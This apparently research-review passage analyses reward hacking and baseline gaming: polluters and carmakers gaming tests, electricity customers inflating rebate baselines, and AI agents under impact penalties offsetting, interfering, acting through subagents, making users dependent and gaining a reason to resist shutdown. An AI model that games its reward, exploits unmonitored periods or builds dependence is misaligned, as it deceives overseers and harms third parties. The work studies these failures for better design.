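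In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework to objectives like this, which include every attribute but give them the wrong relative weights. They prove that, if the possible states have limits in every direction, an agent with wrong weights can end up in any state where raising one attribute would mean lowering another, including the one of these states that people like least. In their example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

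In the delivery example, with a trip worth more than 1, each choice is better than the others in some respect. Staying at the depot keeps things quiet for everyone, taking the main road is the most profitable, and taking the side street avoids disturbing people on the main road. The wrong weights could therefore lead the agent to any of these choices. But wrong weights alone will never lead it to a choice that is worse than another in every respect, such as driving the van around the block before each delivery.

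Cross and colleagues also study objectives that are exactly right in almost every state. In a railway example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, and people value the four possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. If the agent's objective matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1, it is right about three of the four outcomes, but the agent causes a crash because its objective ranks that outcome highest. They prove that when people consider no outcome perfect, an error about a single outcome can produce the worst result.

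These theorems prove only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. In continuous worlds, their proof builds the faulty objective by adding a very narrow spike at the worst state, and they describe the resulting objective as not particularly natural.

### More tools, more unmeasured channels

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI systems. The quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, of which the designer's evaluation covers only K. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among all of them. For each dimension they define a distortion index, which is the weight that the agent's behaviour gives it divided by the weight the designer would want:

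D = λ × (r/w) + (1 − λ) for a dimension that the evaluation covers

D = 1 − λ for a dimension that it does not cover

Here w is the true importance of the dimension and r is its weight in the evaluation. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by an aim it already shares with the designer. If λ is 0.8, the agent weighs unmeasured harm at a fifth of its true importance.

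Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation misses, and that this lowers total welfare. They argue that a designer can calculate the index before releasing a system. The reward model is a program, so the designer can compute how its score responds to each dimension, and can ask experts or users how much each one matters. On their account, a reward model that gives user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy would produce flattery.

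The index is useful for comparing dimensions. It follows from the paper's proof that the dimension with the lowest index gets too little effort and the one with the highest gets too much. Contrary to one of the paper's corollaries, however, an index below 1 does not always mean too little effort on a dimension that the evaluation covers. Suppose quiet on the main road and quiet on the side street matter equally, and the agent has 10 units of effort and gets results in proportion to the square root of effort. The ideal is 5 units for each road. If λ is 0.8 and the evaluation covers only the main road, with a weight of 0.9, the indices are 0.92 for the main road and 0.2 for the side street. The agent then puts about 9.5 units into the main road, almost twice the ideal, even though that road's index is below 1. This happens because total effort is fixed, so effort taken from the side street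 goes to the main road.

Wang and Huang's other main result concerns agents that use tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. They assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality, and that many pairs of tools add one too, because the agent can combine them badly. If every pair adds one, 10 tools produce 55 dimensions and 100 tools produce 5,050. With five checks per tool, a designer covers 91% of the dimensions for 10 tools but 10% for 100. More generally, the share covered falls towards zero unless the amount of evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

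Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without bound, but the theorem is about the number of dimensions, not the amount of harm, and most of the new dimensions might matter very little. Their argument also relies on the loss growing as coverage falls, and the proposition they cite for this shows only that there is some loss.

They also argue that a single overall score cannot solve the problem, because one number contains too little information about so many dimensions. The difference reward is a counterexample, because it is a single number and, if it includes all the harm, the agent has no reason to move harm anywhere. Similarly, a noise meter that covers the whole neighbourhood does not need a separate reading for every pair of streets.

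Wang and Huang label two further claims in the paper as conjectures. The first is that above some level of capability, an agent will start to put some of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate. The second is that making an agent more capable could then leave its designer worse off. Both depend on additional assumptions, and the proofs are incomplete. The paper reports no experiments, but it proposes giving the same model more tools and checking whether its work gets worse in ways the evaluation does not cover.

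### Air pollution on days without monitoring

The best field evidence comes from air pollution monitors that do not run every day. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in outdoor air. A county that exceeds the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Many monitoring sites collect particles on a filter that staff must handle by hand, so the EPA lets these sites run only one day in six to save money. It publishes the monitoring schedule in advance.

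Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure pollution on the other five days. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not the monitor on the ground was running, and measured particles in the whole column of air. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends. In months after a county's readings had exceeded the annual limit, the gap was more than 7%.

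The monitoring calendar is the most plausible cause, because nothing in the weather or the economy is likely to follow a six-day cycle. Zou tested this and found no gap at sites that ran every day. There was also no gap at a group of more than 800 sites that measured other pollutants, mostly on the same calendar, but had no legal limit to enforce. In places where a site closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the closure.

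Zou also looked for signs of who was responsible. When local governments expect bad air, they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. They were about 10% more likely to begin a warning on a monitored day. This increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can be only part of the explanation. But it suggests that officials, who are penalized for bad readings, helped coordinate the response.

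This is gaming, but unlike in the delivery example, the cities seem to have cut pollution on monitored days without adding to it on other days. When monitoring sites closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on the others. If pollution falls by 1.6% on one day in six, the true average falls by about 0.27%, while the monitor records the full 1.6%. Five-sixths of the apparent improvement is not real, but the air is still slightly cleaner than it would have been. Zou's study is good evidence that people exploit gaps in measurement, but not that doing so raises the total harm. For evidence of the latter, Zou cites earlier research on polluters that shifted their activity to regions or industries with weaker rules.

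Sites that ran one day in three had a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. More frequent monitoring may make gaming harder, although Zou warns that these sites can still be gamed. Some operators may also stop the monitor, which would be tampering. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US monitors for suspicious shutdowns and found clusters of them in 14 metropolitan areas.

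### Cars that do better in the test than on the road

Cars can also perform differently in the laboratory and on the road. The European Union regulates the carbon emissions of new cars by their official ratings, so a manufacturer can comply by building a car that emits less in the test but no less in ordinary driving. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) used drivers' fuel purchases and reported odometer readings to see how much fuel cars used in practice, and documented what they call "startling increases in gaming".

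They then used a model of the car market, fitted to the data, to estimate who gained. Buyers lose because false ratings lead some of them to choose the wrong car. They also gain, because gaming is cheaper than real improvements and part of the saving reaches them through lower prices. In an earlier version of the work, Reynaert and Sallee reported that the effect on prices was about ten times as large as the effect of wrong choices, over a wide range of assumptions. Overall, buyers gained even when the ratings fooled them. These results come from simulations, unlike the evidence that gaming increased.

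The third parties, who suffer from climate change, do not share in this gain. Gaming can therefore benefit both the firm and its customers at the expense of everyone else, so customers have little reason to complain. A delivery company's clients would likewise pay slightly less if its vans avoided the charge. In the simulations, the regulation also roughly tripled what a single firm could gain by gaming while all its competitors remained honest, which puts a carmaker that would rather comply honestly at a greater disadvantage.

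### From firms to trained agents

None of these studies trained an agent, so their relevance to software depends on which parts of the explanation still hold. The incentive still holds, because the delivery agent earns 3 more per trip on the side street when only the main road has a charge, and 3 more on the main road when both do. A training algorithm that can learn the good behaviour from a difference of 3 can learn the bad behaviour just as easily, if it sometimes tries the side street.

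The agent also does not need to know that a monitoring calendar exists to exploit it. Suppose the sensor on the main road works only every sixth day, and the agent pays 4 per trip on those days. If the date is among its inputs, it can learn to use the side street on those days and the main road otherwise. If nothing in its inputs distinguishes the days, it faces an average charge of about 0.67 per trip, which is less than the detour costs, so it uses the main road every day. Unlike a regulator dealing with a city, the designer of a program can withhold the date. But traffic or other inputs may follow the same cycle and let the agent tell the days apart.

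The effect could be far larger than 1.6% for a routing program, which can redirect every van at once for 1 per trip. A city can clean its air on a particular day only by persuading drivers and factories to cooperate. Zou found that the largest gaps tended to occur where local industry could adjust easily. Counties with many manufacturers of wood products, which often run below full capacity, were especially likely to have a large gap.

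## Inflating a baseline taken from past behaviour

An agent can gain by behaving worse while a sensor is recording, if the designer later uses that record as the baseline. Cities that cut pollution on monitored days did the opposite, because they wanted the monitor to record their best behaviour. The proof that nobody can game a difference reward assumes that the agent can't influence the subtracted amount, B, but an agent does influence a baseline taken from its own history.

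Designers still use such baselines because nobody can measure what an agent would have done without the charge, and its past behaviour is the obvious substitute. The data usually exist already, and they account for differences between users, such as a hospital and a small flat. People are also more willing to join a scheme that pays them for improving on their usual behaviour than one that bills them for all the harm they do.

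Suppose both roads in the delivery example have accurate sensors, but the designer bills the company only for harm above last month's level, and pays it if harm falls below that level. A trip by the main road does harm worth 4, so it adds 4 to this month's bill. It also raises next month's baseline by 4, which takes 4 off next month's bill. A trip worth 3, which the full charge would have stopped, now goes ahead if the agent values a unit of reward next month at more than a quarter of a unit today. Over a year, the bills add up to the harm in the final month minus the harm in the month before the scheme began, because the months in between cancel out. Using a 12-month average as the baseline doesn't help, because each trip still takes a total of 4 off later bills, spread over twelve months.

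The agent in this scheme still has no reason to make a trip that is worthless to the company, because the later saving never exceeds the charge. It can have a reason if the designer charges for harm on some days and takes the baseline from other days.

### Paying customers to use less electricity

Many electricity programmes have this structure. In demand response, the grid operator declares an "event" when power is short and pays customers to use less than usual for a few hours. A customer's use during a shortage makes power scarcer for everyone else, so the payment works like a Pigouvian charge. The customer receives a rebate for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) by which its use during the event falls below its baseline.

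Wang and Tang (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, describe the usual way to set the baseline, known as High X of Y. The operator takes the customer's use on the last Y days without an event, picks the X highest figures and averages them. They list the rules of three large US grid operators:

| Grid operator | Weekdays | Weekends |
|---|---|---|
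| PJM (mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest) | Highest 4 of 5 | Highest 2 of 3 |
| NYISO (New York) | Highest 5 of 10 | Highest 2 of 3 |
| CAISO (California) | All 10 of 10 | All 4 of 4 |

These baselines can be wrong even if nobody games them. *Eliciting Private User Information for Residential Demand Response* (Zhou, Balandat and colleagues, 2017) divides each measured reduction into an actual reduction and a "virtual" one, which is the error in the baseline. In simulations with meter data from Californian homes, the companies that sell customers' reductions to the grid received payments for virtual reductions, and more accurate baselines reduced these payments. But a baseline that is accurate on data from before the programme can still be gamed, because customers had no reason to inflate their use then.

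### A customer that plans ahead

Wang and Tang model the customer as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a problem in which each choice affects both today's reward and tomorrow's situation. The customer's situation, or state, has three parts: its use on the last Y ordinary days, whether today is an event day, and how much it values electricity today. It then chooses how much to use, and its payoff for the day is:

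payoff = net benefit of the electricity + rebate × (baseline − use)

The net benefit is what the electricity is worth to the customer minus its price. The rebate term applies only on event days when use is below the baseline. Each ordinary day's use replaces the oldest figure in the record, while event days leave the record unchanged. The customer maximises its total expected payoff over the season.

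Their Theorem 8 shows that this customer uses the same or less on event days than it would without the programme, and the same or more on ordinary days. Use on an event day does not enter the record, so the customer considers only that day's payoff, and the rebate favours using less. An ordinary day offers no rebate, but higher use can raise the baseline and with it later rebates.

Using less on event days is the purpose of the programme. Using more on ordinary days is usually gaming, because it raises the payment for an event without any further cut in use. The exception is a customer whose recent use happened to be low. Another of their theorems shows that a customer responds to an event only if its baseline is high enough, so this customer may ignore the event, and a little inflation could lead it to respond. Suppose a customer normally uses 10 kWh and would cut this to 6 if it responded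 to the rebate. If the difficulty of giving up each further kWh rises steadily, the customer responds only when its baseline is at least 8 kWh.

### Why a small inflation pays

Suppose the customer uses d extra kWh on each of the X days that count. The baseline is the average of those days, so it also rises by d. If k events take place before the days drop out of the record, the customer earns k × rebate × d more. The extra use costs it X × d times the net cost of a wasted kWh. Inflation therefore pays when:

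k × rebate > X × net cost of a wasted kWh

PJM's weekday rule sets the baseline by averaging a customer's electricity use over four days. If the rebate and the retail price are both 12 cents per kilowatt-hour and the customer has no use for the extra electricity, inflating the baseline is profitable only if more than four events occur before the baseline is updated.

However, the first extra kWh is usually worth something. A customer already using its preferred amount of power values one more kWh at almost exactly its price. If it runs the air conditioning a little longer, it pays for the power but also gets a slightly cooler room. The net cost is therefore close to zero at first and grows as the room gets colder than anyone wants.

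Suppose this net cost starts at zero and rises by 3 cents for each kWh added. Under PJM's rule, with two events, the results in cents are:

| Extra use on each of the four days | Net cost | Extra rebates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kWh | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| 2 kWh | 24 | 48 | 24 |
| 3 kWh | 54 | 72 | 18 |
| 4 kWh | 96 | 96 | 0 |

The best choice is 2 kWh. The customer uses 8 kWh more than it otherwise would over the four days and collects 48 cents for reductions that never happened. The cost grows with the square of the inflation while the rebates grow in proportion to it, so some inflation is profitable for any customer that expects to respond to an event while the inflated day still counts toward its baseline. A lower rebate or a larger X reduces the most profitable amount of inflation, but not to zero. An agent that controls a battery or a water heater can inflate its baseline at lower cost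 by moving use into the hours that count instead of wasting power.

Such a baseline also discourages lasting improvements. Greentech Media's *Peak-Time Rebates* points out that the baseline weakens the incentive to save power on the other high-demand days used to calculate it, and that a more efficient air conditioner lowers the baseline as well as use during events. The article cites a study of customers in Anaheim, California, in which the economist Frank Wolak found that the weaker incentive had a significant effect. Similarly, a delivery company that bought quieter vans under the monthly scheme would be paid for only one month, after which its baseline would fall to match the new noise level.

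### The simulated household

Wang and Tang then calculated how much a customer would manipulate the baseline. They took one apartment's electricity use at 9 a.m. on 93 weekdays in 2015 and added random noise to create 100 versions of the season. The chance of an event was 20% after an ordinary day and 40% after an event day. The retail price was 12 cents per kWh, and they tried rebates of 6, 12 and 18 cents. They measured manipulation by how much the programme raised the error in the baseline, as a percentage of the customer's normal use.

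Higher rebates led to more manipulation. With a seven-day record, manipulation first rose and then fell as X, the number of days averaged into the baseline, increased. It was lowest when X was 6 or 7. With a rebate of 6 cents, half the retail price, manipulation was fairly low once X reached 3 and almost zero when X was 7. The near-zero result may partly reflect the simulation's design, because the customer could choose between only ten levels of use, which may have been too coarse to allow the small increases that would still be profitable.

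When the baseline averaged every day on record, varying the length of the record between three and seven days made almost no difference. The formula above gives the same result, because with twice as many days on record, each day counts half as much but about twice as many events take place before that day drops out of the record.

With a small X, the customer also inflates more on days when its use is already high and less on days when it is low. If only the highest of ten days counts, extra use raises the baseline only when it sets a new maximum, which is more likely on a day of high use. Wang and Tang prove this result for an approximation to the High X of Y rule that was within about 5% of the true baseline, apart from some outliers.

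They conclude that a low rebate and a large X can keep manipulation down. However, a low rebate also gives customers less reason to cut their use during events.

In this study, a program computes the customer's best policy from the customer's preferences and the chance of an event. A learning agent would have to discover by trial and error that using power on Monday raised a payment the following week. An agent trained to maximise only the same day's reward would not learn this, because the benefit always comes later. An agent trained on total reward over the season has an incentive to inflate its baseline, and the policy it needs can be simple. For records of up to ten days, where an exact solution takes too much computing, Wang and Tang started from a rule that, on every ordinary day, adds to normal use a fixed fraction of a figure such as recent maximum use. The most profitable fraction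 was between 12% and 15%.

### The stadium lights

The best-known real case involved a baseline from the same day. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets in the United States, settled an investigation of Enerwise in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). Enerwise sold its customers' reductions in electricity use to the grid operator PJM.

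On 24 September 2010, PJM declared an emergency event that would begin two hours later. Witnesses in Baltimore told PJM that the Camden Yards baseball park immediately turned on its stadium lights, although the Orioles had no game there that day. One of PJM's accepted methods compared a customer's electricity use during an event with its use in the two hours before, so turning on the lights in those hours made the later reduction look larger. The stadium's staff testified that in 2009 Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything" they could before events.

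PJM noticed the unusual pattern, so neither Enerwise nor the stadium received any payment based on the extra load in 2010. Enerwise agreed to a penalty of $780,000 and to spend $500,000 on better metering and controls. It also gave up $20,726 in profits, but these came from backup generators that it had registered for the programme even though it knew they could not reliably run together. Enerwise accepted the facts without admitting or denying that it had broken the rules.

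The programme allowed at most ten events between June and September, far fewer than in Wang and Tang's simulation, where the stated probabilities imply an event on a quarter of days. But customers had two hours' notice, so they did not have to guess when an event would come. Events could last up to six hours. If the programme had paid a simple rebate per kWh, using an extra kWh in each of the two hours before a six-hour event would have raised the baseline by one kWh in every hour of the event. In the formula, k would be 6 and X would be 2, so even useless consumption would be profitable if the rebate were more than a third of the retail price. This inflation is also more harmful than inflation on ordinary days, because the extra demand comes just as the grid is running short.

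A ten-day average can be far too low on an unusually hot day, so a designer may have good reason to look at the hours before an event. For this reason, California's rule adjusts the average by up to 20% in either direction. Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* that each customer in their model would respond by raising its use before the event by the full 20%, which inflates both the baseline and the payment by 20%.

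Tests of whether customers can deliver their reductions can be gamed in similar ways. Before a test in August 2009, the stadium raised its load on Enerwise's instructions, and Enerwise sent an engineer to get both generators running together just for the test. Grid operators still rely on such tests. In November 2025, according to the Troutman Energy Report, FERC accepted stricter testing requirements from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States.

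### Asking customers for their baseline

A programme can stop customers from inflating their record by taking the baseline from similar customers outside it. A customer cannot raise that baseline by using more power unless it also controls an account in the comparison group. Muthirayan and colleagues report that such control groups give more accurate baselines than averages of past use, but require extra metering.

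They propose instead that customers report their own baselines. The company running the programme then calls on some customers at random to reduce their use, and these customers receive a rebate for each kWh their use falls below their reported baseline. The others pay a penalty for each kWh their use falls below theirs.

A customer that overstates its baseline by 1 kWh gains the rebate if the company calls on it. Otherwise it must either pay the penalty or buy a kWh for which it has no use. If the penalty is at least as high as the retail price, overstating does not pay when:

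chance of a call × rebate ≤ chance of no call × retail price

In their example, the retail price is $0.15 and the rebate has to be $1.15 to persuade even the most reluctant customers. The company can then call on each customer at most 11.5% of the time. Muthirayan and colleagues prove that under these conditions customers report truthfully, and those the company calls give up all the electricity they are willing to do without. If the company calls more often, a customer does best by making the highest report possible.

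Getting honest reports is expensive in this scheme. To obtain 100 kWh from customers who can each give up 5 kWh, the company needs 20 of them at a time, but it has to recruit about 170 because it can call on each only rarely. It also pays everyone the rebate that the most reluctant customer requires. The total cost is $1.51 per kWh, compared with a theoretical minimum of $0.71 for schemes of this type.

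A second version brings the cost down to $0.84. Customers also report how much each kWh is worth to them, and the company sets each customer's rebate from the other customers' reports, much as Clarke's rule does in an auction. The proof of honest reporting for both figures assumes that customers do not know how the company sorts them into groups. A learning agent that took part many times might be able to work this out.

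Both versions assume that the customer knows exactly how much electricity it will want. In practice, a customer might honestly forecast 5 kWh and then need only 4. If the company did not call on the customer, the customer would have to pay the penalty or waste 1 kWh to avoid it.

The proofs also assume that electricity beyond the true baseline is worth nothing to the customer, which makes even the first overstated kWh costly. *Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs* (Vuelvas, Ruiz and Gruosso, 2018) uses a more realistic model in which the value of extra electricity declines gradually. In its contract, a customer that receives no call pays for its whole reported baseline even if it uses less. But the customer can use the extra electricity, and if the overstatement is small, that electricity is worth almost what it costs, so overstating is again nearly free.

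Suppose the earlier customer, whose net cost rises by 3 cents with each extra kWh, is offered a rebate of 12 cents. If the company calls on the customer one day in ten, the most profitable overstatement under this contract is about 0.44 kWh. If it calls one day in a hundred, the most profitable overstatement is about 0.04 kWh. Vuelvas and colleagues prove that reports become truthful only as the chance of a call approaches zero, when the programme hardly uses the customer.

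### Learning the baseline from responses to the rebate

Customers may not know their baselines or may not want to reveal them. *Online Learning for Incentive-Based Demand Response* (Muthirayan and Khargonekar, 2023) proposes that the operator infer each baseline while the programme is running. The operator offers a rebate every day, varying it slightly at first and then letting it settle. It fits a straight line to the customer's use at different rebates and takes the predicted use at zero rebate as the baseline.

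The customers in this model know the method and look a fixed number of days ahead, so they distort their use to raise later baselines. Muthirayan and Khargonekar prove that the inflation on day t shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, because each new day influences the estimate less. The operator's regret is its total cost minus what it would have paid had it known the true baselines. Over T days, this regret grows no faster than (log T)². They report that it would grow like T^(1/3) if the operator instead left customers alone for a while and used their average consumption as the baseline.

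They call their scheme significantly better, but these growth rates leave out constant factors. If the factors were equal, (log T)² would be the larger of the two from the first week until about day 24 million. The comparison is therefore of little use for judging a programme that runs for a few years.

The theorem also assumes that each customer's preferences stay the same apart from random variation, and that the benefit of electricity follows a particular quadratic formula. Its guarantee covers the operator's expected cost, not the accuracy of any one customer's baseline. Since the rebate soon stops varying, the operator learns little from later days about how a customer responds to it, so neither chance errors nor deliberate distortions from the first few days average out. The further ahead a customer looks, the more it can gain from such a distortion.

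## Changing what would have happened without the agent

A designer can avoid relying on an agent's own record by taking the baseline from a hypothetical world in which the agent does nothing. For the van, that means using the noise there would have been without it instead of last month's noise, which depends on what the van did. The agent can still affect this baseline, because the designer has to start the calculation from a real situation, which the agent may have helped to create.

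Most research on such baselines concerns impact penalties. An impact penalty is a deduction from an AI agent's reward for changing the world relative to a baseline, and it is meant to prevent damage that the designer did not think to list. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) study in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step:

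task reward − β × distance between the actual state and the baseline state

β sets the strength of the penalty. A Pigouvian charge requires an estimate of harm, while an impact penalty usually treats any large change or any loss of options as if it were harmful.

### Three baselines and what each one rewards

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began work. The agent is also penalised for changes other people make after that, so it gains by preventing them. A delivery agent penalised for every departure from the street's original noise level would gain by keeping a new café from opening. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and demonstrate it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Nobody can restore the starting state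 once the customer has eaten, so the agent incurs a smaller penalty if it knocks the sushi off.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the agent now incurs a penalty for the good it does. In another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so after collecting the reward, the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own effects to reduce the penalty is called offsetting.

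Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which at each step is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

The simplest form of the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized for it. To correct this, Krakovna and colleagues compare two forecasts, which they call inaction rollouts. One begins with the agent's action and the other with doing nothing, and both assume that the agent does nothing afterwards.

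Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents in these small grid worlds for 10,000 episodes each and averaged the results over 20 runs. For each design they tried eight penalty strengths and kept the best, so a failure means none of the eight worked. The table gives their results for one measure of distance, relative reachability, which is based on how many states have become harder for the agent to reach than they would be from the baseline, or impossible to reach.

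| Desired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Keep the rescued vase off the belt | Passed | Failed in three of four versions | Passed |
| Avoid pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck | Passed | Passed | Passed |

In the sushi test, the penalty with the starting-state baseline caused the unwanted behaviour. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone and scored 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is the unwanted one. With the starting-state baseline, it scored 0. In the vase test, the one version of the inaction penalty that avoided offsetting counted only irreversible losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent was not penalised for it and had no penalty to offset.

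The stepwise agents used rollouts in every test, so the experiments do not show how these agents behave without rollouts. The claim that the version without rollouts misses delayed effects therefore rests on a straightforward argument rather than a test. The agents also had a perfect model for predicting the results of inaction, which a designer outside a simulator would not have.

Newer systems still use these baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction because this baseline penalises each action only once and never penalises doing nothing. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen features of their surroundings and penalises any change in the other features from their starting state. The sushi test suggests that this penalty would encourage interference if other people shared those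 surroundings.

### Paying for the vase before it breaks

One drawback of rollouts is that they can penalize an agent for harm it goes on to prevent. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door, because the forecast assumes that it does nothing afterwards. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door.

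Suppose the vase is worth 6 and the effort of closing the door lowers the agent's reward by 1. Closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty, so it leaves the door open. If the penalty counts changes in either direction, closing the door also adds a penalty of 6, because it changes what happens to the vase. With the inaction baseline, the agent avoids the penalty for the vase by closing the door in time, so it does. But that same baseline led it to put the other vase back on the belt.

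So the designer wants the agent to undo some of its effects and leave others alone. Lindner and colleagues separate these effects into means and results. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, while keeping the vase unbroken was the purpose of taking it off the belt. A penalty that measures only the distance between two worlds cannot tell the two apart.

In later work, Krakovna and colleagues proposed using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. The agent would then lose reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues raised three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished task. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched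 off.

In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise in which the designer compares following a plan for a limited period with doing nothing for that period. The agent then has a reason to close doors soon after opening them, but not to reverse changes from long ago that people now rely on. The penalty still doesn't cover effects that appear after the period ends.

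A charge on harm avoids much of this trade-off if it also pays the agent for reducing harm. The agent pays 6 when it opens the door and gets 6 back when it closes it, so closing the door is worth the effort. The agent earns the value of the vase by taking it off the belt and would lose that value by putting it back. If the forecasts are accurate and long enough, the payments add up to the harm that occurred minus the harm that would have occurred if the agent had never acted, because the intermediate forecasts cancel out. But such a charge requires the designer to know which changes are harmful, and impact penalties are meant for designers who don't know this. Lindner and colleagues argue that impact penalties also need some notion of which effects are good or bad.

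### Acting through a subagent or another person

An agent that is penalized only for its own actions can avoid the penalty by getting something else to act for it. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that builds a second agent, or subagent, with the same goal and then does nothing. From then on, the first agent's latest action is always "do nothing", so the actual world matches the stepwise baseline and the penalty is zero, however much the subagent changes. Armstrong shows that this holds for every measure of distance, as long as the world has no randomness.

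Krakovna objected in the discussion of Armstrong's post that this applies only to a baseline without rollouts. With rollouts, the forecast made when the agent builds the subagent includes what the subagent will do later, so the agent is penalized for those effects before they happen.

Armstrong replied that a single penalty in advance might still be smaller than the penalty for any useful action the agent could take itself. Part of the reason is that, with rollouts, an agent can be penalized repeatedly for ordinary work. If it is driving along a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so every turn of the wheel changes the outcome and may incur a penalty. A subagent could make the same turns without further penalties.

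Rollouts also fail to fully restrain a subagent if the penalty measures only what the first agent can do. Some impact penalties are meant to stop an agent from gaining power, so they rise with any increase in its ability to reach various goals. In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent would be penalized for becoming able to teleport to a red button. A subagent can gain that ability without adding to the penalty, as long as it does not press the button. Naiff and Goel explain that this trick works against penalties for gaining abilities but not directly against penalties for losing them, because a subagent's new powers do not restore an option that the first agent has lost.

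Armstrong's remedy is a penalty that does not depend on who acts. His earlier proposal with Benjamin Levinstein, known as "twenty billion questions", would compare a huge list of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, with what they would have been without the agent. The agent cannot avoid this penalty by building a subagent, because changes to the world count whoever makes them. But this works only with the inaction baseline. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, the penalty falls to zero once the agent builds a subagent and stops acting. A designer who wants to rule out subagents in this way must therefore use the inaction baseline, which brings back the problem of offsetting.

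The agent may be able to persuade a person to act instead of building anything itself. Suppose the delivery agent tells a freelance driver about the side street, and the driver makes a trip there that does 6 worth of harm. A difference reward holds everyone else's moves fixed when it removes the agent, so it counts the driver's trip both with and without the agent's message. The harm cancels, and the agent isn't charged for it.

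To prevent this, the designer would have to predict what the driver would have done without the message and charge the agent for the difference. The charge would then cover choices that other people make in response to the agent, including ones they have every right to make. The agent could lower its charge by restricting those choices, like the agent that keeps sushi from a hungry customer. If the designer leaves people's responses out of the charge, the agent gains by causing harm through them.

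### Making others dependent

A baseline of inaction is also misleading when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would crash the car and spill the coffee anyway. An agent therefore has a reason to put itself in situations where stopping would seriously harm others.

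In a hypothetical example, an agent helps several delivery companies plan routes and receives a difference reward each month, measured against what would have happened if it had done nothing that month. It can share its traffic data so that the companies plan better trips themselves, or it can plan the trips for them, after which they dismiss their own planners and can no longer cope without it.

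| What the agent does | Welfare with the agent | Welfare if it stops | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares its data | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Makes the companies dependent | 95 | 50 | 45 |

Welfare is 5 lower when the companies depend on the agent, but the agent's reward is 25 higher:

change in reward = change in welfare − change in baseline

25 = −5 − (−30)

The agent loses 5 by lowering welfare and gains 30 by lowering the baseline. In general, the agent benefits when others depend on it, provided their dependence lowers the baseline more than it lowers welfare, so the agent gains most by becoming hard to replace. This can happen even if the designer has measured every figure correctly.

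Alignment requires that the agent be unable to affect the subtracted term, even through its earlier actions. This condition fails here because the agent's earlier work has already changed how well the companies would cope without it, although each month's reward is still factored for that month's work.

If the agent had never started, welfare would have been 80. If the designer always subtracts that amount, sharing earns the agent 20 and dependence earns it 15, so the agent shares its data.

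Rollouts can also correct the error if they extend far enough into the future. If the agent makes the companies dependent and then stops, forecast welfare is 50 a month instead of 80. With a ten-month forecast, the agent is therefore charged 300 in advance. Dependence still brings in 25 more per month than sharing, so the agent gains overall if it expects to work for more than 12 months.

Whether an agent can gain by lowering its baseline also depends on the learning method. COMA makes its comparison only at the present step, so it would not reward the agent for lowering later baselines. Castellini and colleagues' method adds up later difference rewards, so it can be gamed this way. In neither experiment could an agent make others dependent on it.

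### Testing for an incentive to change the baseline

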